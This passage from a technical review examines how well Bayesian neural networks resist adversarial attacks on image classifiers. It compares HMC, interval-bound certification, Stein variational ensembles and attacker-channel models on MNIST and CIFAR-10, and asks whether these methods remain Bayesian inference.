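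### The advantage of HMC in rejection

HMC did better than the other methods in every test of rejection under PGD. On MNIST it scored 60.16% under the two-stage attack, above the 50% of random rejection, although Feng and colleagues write that all methods came close to the minimum. Since PGD had reduced HMC's accuracy to 0.57%, most of this score must come from differences in uncertainty between clean and attacked images. HMC's errors were also less confident. Its average loss on the MNIST images that the detector kept was 4.5, compared with 10 to 11 for the other three methods. On Fashion-MNIST, and with foreign images on both datasets, HMC scored between 41% and 47%, worse than random rejection.

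A better approximation of the posterior may therefore give some protection against attacks on uncertainty, even though it gave none against attacks on the label. But the attack may have been less effective on the HMC network. The attack's second stage lowered that network's MNIST score by only three points, compared with 21 for function-space VI. Feng and colleagues do not report whether a larger ε or a better starting point would have lowered it further.

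These HMC samples may also not have followed the exact posterior closely. Feng and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST images, discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100. Each sample came from 20 steps of size 0.001. With the usual settings for HMC, this moves a typical weight by about 0.02 per sample and, if successive moves are independent, by about 0.2 over all 100, so the chain may have explored only a small part of the posterior. They also say that this configuration reached about 96% accuracy, but their results list 99.26%, so the published figures may come from a different run.

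Feng and colleagues describe the HMC network as having only 100,000 parameters, and they leave open whether a larger BNN trained with HMC would be more robust. The layers they list for the small network add up to more than 400,000 parameters, so HMC may have been run on a smaller version than the other methods. For large networks, the only evidence comes from approximate methods. They suggest that function-space VI resisted strong attacks on uncertainty better than the other two methods in ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, however, its lead under the two-stage attack was at most 0.4 points, and under ordinary PGD it scored two points less than dropout.

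The rejection tests also had no fixed-weight network for comparison. Such a network has no model uncertainty, but it does have total uncertainty, which the detector used. The results show that an attacker can defeat rejection in a variational BNN, but not whether random weights make this harder. Feng and colleagues used only the standard values of ε in these tests and left the effect of smaller changes on detection for later work.

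## Later ways to train Bayesian networks against attacks

Adv-BNN trains on images from PGD, which may miss the worst permitted change, and its Gaussian distribution over weights may cover only a small part of the posterior. In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Wicker, Chen and colleagues replaced the attack with a mathematical bound on the worst outcome. Doan and colleagues replaced the Gaussian distribution with a set of networks trained to differ from one another. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua made the attacker a random part of the probability model.

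The most certain result is from Wicker and colleagues, who proved that one of their BNNs classifies about 75% of MNIST test images correctly under any attack at ε = 0.1. But neither they nor Arce and colleagues trained a fixed-weight network in the same way for comparison, so their experiments cannot show what the random weights contributed. Doan and colleagues report a gain over adversarial training with fixed weights, but it may come from using several networks instead of one.

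| Method | Image datasets and limits | Attack | Fixed-weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker and colleagues | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1; CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | Averaged-gradient PGD, plus bounds that need no attack | Published results only |
| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and STL-10, ε = 0.035 | PGD, with averaged gradients in training | Adversarial training |
| Arce and colleagues | MNIST, Euclidean length 2 | 50-step PGD and three others | None |

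### Training on bounds instead of attacks

Wicker and colleagues change the likelihood. For each image, they combine the probability of the true class on the original with the lowest probability that any permitted change could produce:

$$\lambda\,p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda)\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p(y \mid x+\delta, w)$$

They set λ to 0.25, so the worst case counts three times as much as the original image. The prior and the KL penalty stay the same, so the new likelihood works with Bayes by Backprop, HMC and several other methods.

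Computing the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem, and no known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in general. Interval bound propagation (IBP), a technique from research on fixed-weight networks, instead computes a lower bound on the minimum. It tracks the range of values each unit could take. Suppose a unit has weights 0.5 and −0.3, and its inputs are 0.6 and 0.2, each of which the attacker may change by up to 0.1. The unit's value is 0.24 without an attack. The attacker can move it by at most 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08, so its range is 0.16 to 0.32. IBP passes these ranges to the next layer. At the output, it combines the lowest logit for the true class with the highest logit for every other class, which gives a lower bound on the true class's probability.

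The bound can be loose because IBP ignores how the values of different units are related. If the next layer subtracts one such unit from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but IBP gives a range of −0.16 to 0.16.

Unlike IBP, PGD can overestimate the true minimum probability but never underestimate it. Training can therefore raise PGD's estimate while leaving the true minimum low. The true minimum is never below the IBP bound, so raising that bound raises the guaranteed minimum.

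The same method can certify a prediction after training. Wicker and colleagues run IBP on each sampled network, then average the lower bounds for the true class and the upper bounds for each other class. Suppose three networks have lower bounds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 for "cat" and upper bounds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for "dog", the only other class. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so no permitted change to the image can turn the mean prediction into "dog", even though the third network alone has no guarantee.

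This calculation allows the attacker a different change for each network. A real attacker must use the same change for all of them, so the true robust accuracy may be higher than the certified figure. The guarantee applies to a fixed set of sampled networks. If the defender samples new networks for every prediction, the guarantee holds only with a certain statistical confidence.

### What the certificates cover

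On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using five inference methods. After ordinary training, certified accuracy was zero for all five. Training on PGD images raised accuracy under PGD to around 80% but left certified accuracy at zero. Training with IBP gave similar accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy of up to about 75% on MNIST and 73% on Fashion-MNIST. Certified accuracy can be zero even when some images have no successful attack, because the bound may be too loose.

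The best MNIST result came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during ordinary gradient descent. With Bayes by Backprop, reducing λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised certified accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. At ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit, the best certified accuracy was about 50%, and accuracy on clean images was around 60%. Feng and colleagues note that certified defences in general give guarantees only for changes much smaller than those in standard attack tests.

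Wicker and colleagues also used a tighter bounding method to find the largest ε at which each image was provably safe. On average, this ε was about twice as large after IBP training as after ordinary or PGD training, so the improvement does not come only from training and testing with the same bound.

They describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best published results for fixed-weight networks, but they did not train such a network themselves. Because IBP training works without random weights, it could account for the whole improvement. Their HMC results also provide little evidence about exact Bayesian inference, because with the new likelihood the chain started from a network already trained by gradient descent and kept only 25 samples.

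The accuracies under PGD are less reliable than the certificates. Feng and colleagues found two familiar errors in the attack code, which applies softmax twice and averages gradients instead of attacking the mean prediction. They say these errors raised the measured robust accuracy of HMC on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 from around 6% to 40%.

That 6% agrees with the 6.73% they measured for their own HMC network, which had a different design and no robust training. It does not appear to come from a new test of the networks that Wicker and colleagues trained with IBP. It also cannot invalidate the certificates, which do not depend on any attack. If a network has a certified accuracy of 73%, no attack at the same ε can reduce its accuracy below 73%. The 40% therefore probably comes from a network without a useful certificate.

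### Keeping the networks apart

Doan and colleagues object that Adv-BNN's independent Gaussians can represent only one of the posterior's many peaks. They argue that adversarially training such a BNN leads to mode collapse, where all the sampled networks are near the same solution and may share its weaknesses.

They use Stein variational gradient descent, which trains several complete networks at once. With n networks, each training step changes the weights of network i by

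$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - s\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla_{w_j} L(w_j) - \frac{\gamma}{n}\,\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Big]$$

where s is the step size, L is the training loss and k measures how close two networks' weights are. The first term reduces the loss, using gradients from all the networks but giving more weight to nearby ones. The second pushes the networks apart, with a strength set by γ. The closeness k is 1 for identical networks, 0.61 for two networks at the median distance and 0.01 at three times that distance, so networks that are already far apart hardly affect each other.

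The training images come from averaged-gradient PGD. To the loss on these images, Doan and colleagues add a penalty on the difference in information gain, I, between the clean and attacked versions:

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\,\big|I(x) - I(x_{\text{adv}})\big|$$

Information gain is the same quantity as model uncertainty, which measures how much the networks disagree. The researchers reason that a robust model should learn as much from an attacked image as from the original, because the attack adds nothing informative.

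Suppose two networks agree on a clean picture of a cat. After an attack, one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Information gain rises from zero to 0.37 nats, which the penalty discourages. But if the attack lowers the probability to 0.1 in both networks, they still agree, so there is no penalty even though both are wrong. The rest of the loss must therefore protect against errors the networks share. The penalty also makes detectors like the one Smith and Gal proposed less effective, because they need model uncertainty to be higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

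Doan and colleagues prove that minimising their objective allows the average loss on attacked images to approach that on clean images. They assume that the two kinds of image have sufficiently similar distributions, which they call a mild assumption. Unlike the IBP certificates, a bound on average loss gives no guarantee for a particular image.

They report up to 20% better robustness than adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD at ε = 0.035, on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Of the three studies, only this one claims a direct gain over adversarially trained fixed-weight networks. But the finished classifier is an ensemble that averages a fixed set of networks, so no weights are random at prediction, and a white-box attacker has access to every network. Isolating the effect of the Bayesian method would require a comparison with an ensemble of the same number of fixed-weight networks, each trained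 adversarially.

The choice of attack matters more here than for Adv-BNN because this method deliberately makes the networks differ. Averaged-gradient PGD is weakest when the networks disagree, since it concentrates on those it has already fooled. If the final tests also used that attack, mean-prediction PGD could lower the reported accuracy. Feng and colleagues call the point about mode collapse interesting, but they did not re-test the method.

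### The attacker as a random channel

In Arce and colleagues' framework, the designer describes the attacker by a probability distribution, which they call a channel. Given an image x and weights w, the channel A produces an altered image x′, and the likelihood averages over the possible results:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim A(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

The channel can be an ordinary attack with random noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a separate neural network trained to produce attacks. The method becomes standard adversarial training if the channel always returns the worst permitted image and a single set of weights with a flat prior replaces the distribution over weights.

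Arce and colleagues fit the weights by variational inference. The evidence lower bound now contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is hard to estimate without bias, so they replace it with the average of the logarithms. If two equally likely attacks leave the true class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is log 0.5 = −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The replacement is always a lower bound on the original term, and it more heavily penalises a network that fails against some attacks.

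They tested small convolutional BNNs on MNIST, allowing attacks to change each image by a Euclidean length of up to 2. A change of length 2 spread evenly over the image is about 0.07 per pixel. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a change about four times as long. The table gives accuracy for four ways of training with attacks and for an undefended BNN.

| Training images | Clean | One-step PGD | 50-step PGD | Combined attack |
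|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% |
| Half clean, half one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% |
| The same, with random noise added to the attacks | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% |
| Mixture of noise and three one-step attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% |
| Half clean, half from an attack network | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% |

The second row is the study's version of adversarial training. Adding random noise to its attacked images raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 14% to 67%, which Arce and colleagues attribute to modelling the attacker as random. However, the version without noise is weak because it trains on attacks with one step instead of many. It also seems to have trained badly, since its accuracy on clean digits was nine points below that of the undefended network. In another experiment, on predicting Californian house prices, its typical error under PGD was 1.69, against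 0.43 with no defence. The comparison therefore does not show that a random attacker model improves on well-executed adversarial training.

Every network in the table is a variational BNN, including the adversarial-training baseline. The difference in results came from noise in the training images, which one could add just as easily when training a fixed-weight network. Arce and colleagues do not specify whether PGD used averaged gradients or the gradient of the mean prediction.

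The combined attack takes 25 steps to change the label and 25 to change the uncertainty. Arce and colleagues attribute it to Feng and colleagues, whose two-stage attack lowers the uncertainty so that the system accepts a wrong answer. On digits, Arce and colleagues instead raise the uncertainty, which moves the class probabilities closer together and can undo some of the first stage's errors. That would explain why the undefended network had 53% accuracy under the combined attack but 6% under plain PGD. Plain 50-step PGD is the stricter test of accuracy for every network in the table.

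To test rejection, they mixed MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST images and used attacks to make the network less certain about the digits and more certain about the clothing. They then discarded the half of the images with the highest uncertainty. The BNNs trained on the mixture and on the attack network had the highest accuracy on the remaining images at every attack size.

But the mixture-trained BNN was still very confident in many of its errors. Its average loss under 50-step PGD was 2.88, worse than the 2.30 it would have got by giving every digit a probability of 0.1. If almost all of this loss came from the 30% of images it misclassified, the network gave their true classes a typical probability below 1 in 10,000.

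The framework also includes a defence at prediction time. To infer which clean image the attacker probably started from, it weights 100 training images by how likely the channel was to turn each one into the image received. One version had 81% accuracy under 50-step PGD, more than any network in the table, but only 89% on clean images. It took about 2.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for an ordinary BNN. The weighting step can hide useful gradients, so a white-box test has to attack the whole procedure. Arce and colleagues do not say whether theirs did.

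### Whether these methods are Bayesian inference

Feng and colleagues object that Adv-BNN and the methods of Wicker and of Doan are not Bayesian inference in the usual sense. Raising the evidence lower bound brings q closer to the original posterior only if the bound uses the original likelihood and data. Adv-BNN and the method of Doan and colleagues replace the training images with attacked ones that change during training, and the latter also adds a penalty. Wicker and colleagues change the likelihood. In each case, the best q under the new objective is generally not the best approximation to the original posterior.

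This means that known properties of the Bayesian posterior, such as those in the cancelling-gradients theorem, do not automatically apply to these networks. It also removes the usual justification for reading the spread of the sampled networks as uncertainty about the weights. It does not imply that the networks are less robust.

One reply is that the new objective may correspond to the posterior of a different model. Wicker and colleagues take this view and describe their robust likelihood as a well-defined probability. However, the worst change depends on the class, so the worst-case probabilities may not form a distribution over the labels. Suppose that permitted changes can move a network's probability for "cat" anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, with "dog" the only alternative. The worst-case probabilities are then 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", which add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

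Arce and colleagues offer a more complete answer because they include the attacker in the model from the start. In their model, the channel alters each training image, and the label then depends on the altered image. They call the posterior of this model the robust posterior and approximate it with variational inference. It still differs from the posterior Feng and colleagues have in mind, but it follows from stated assumptions by the ordinary rules of probability.

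The answer works only if the channel does not use the true label, because in the model the label comes after the attack. But the attacks in the experiments do use it, and the attack network takes it as an input. The probabilities may then not add up to 1, as in the example above. An attack on the class that the network predicts would avoid this problem.

Ye and Zhu's earlier *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) has a more basic inconsistency. It puts a distribution over attacked datasets and alternates between sampling weights and sampling attacks. A higher loss makes a set of weights less probable but an attack more probable. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution over weights and attacks can have both properties, so the procedure does not sample from any valid posterior. They add that it may still be useful in practice.

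Another way to answer the objection is to drop the requirement for a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses generalised Bayesian inference, in which a loss takes the place of the negative log-likelihood. Let ℓ(w) be the total loss of network w under the worst attacks. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(w)] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{robust}}) - \log Z, \qquad p_{\text{robust}}(w) = \frac{p(w)\,e^{-\ell(w)}}{Z}$$

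where p is the prior and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Minimising the left-hand side therefore brings q as close as possible to a definite target, just as ordinary variational inference does. The target is a distribution that favours weights with low loss under attack, and it needs no account of how the labels arose.

The identity requires a loss that depends on one network at a time. Wicker and colleagues' objective meets this condition. Adv-BNN's objective does not, because its attacker chooses a single change against the whole distribution. Doan and colleagues' penalty also fails to meet it, because it compares the networks with each other. The 2025 paper applies the idea only to linear regression and related models, deriving bounds on their loss on new data, so it provides no evidence about image classifiers.

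### RobustBench as the yardstick

Any method, Bayesian or not, needs accuracy comparable to that of the best fixed-weight networks. Feng and colleagues refer to RobustBench, a standardised benchmark introduced in 2021. They write that, after nearly a decade of research, only defences that use adversarial training have held up at the usual perturbation limits, and that these defences now set the standard.

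Wicker and colleagues' CIFAR-10 certificates cover perturbations only up to an eighth of the usual limit of 8/255, and Arce and colleagues did not use CIFAR-10. Doan and colleagues' limit of 0.035 is slightly larger than 8/255, so their method is the easiest to compare with results at the usual limit. A fair comparison would run AutoAttack or mean-prediction PGD at 8/255 on their set of networks and on an equally large ensemble of adversarially trained fixed-weight networks with the same design and training data.
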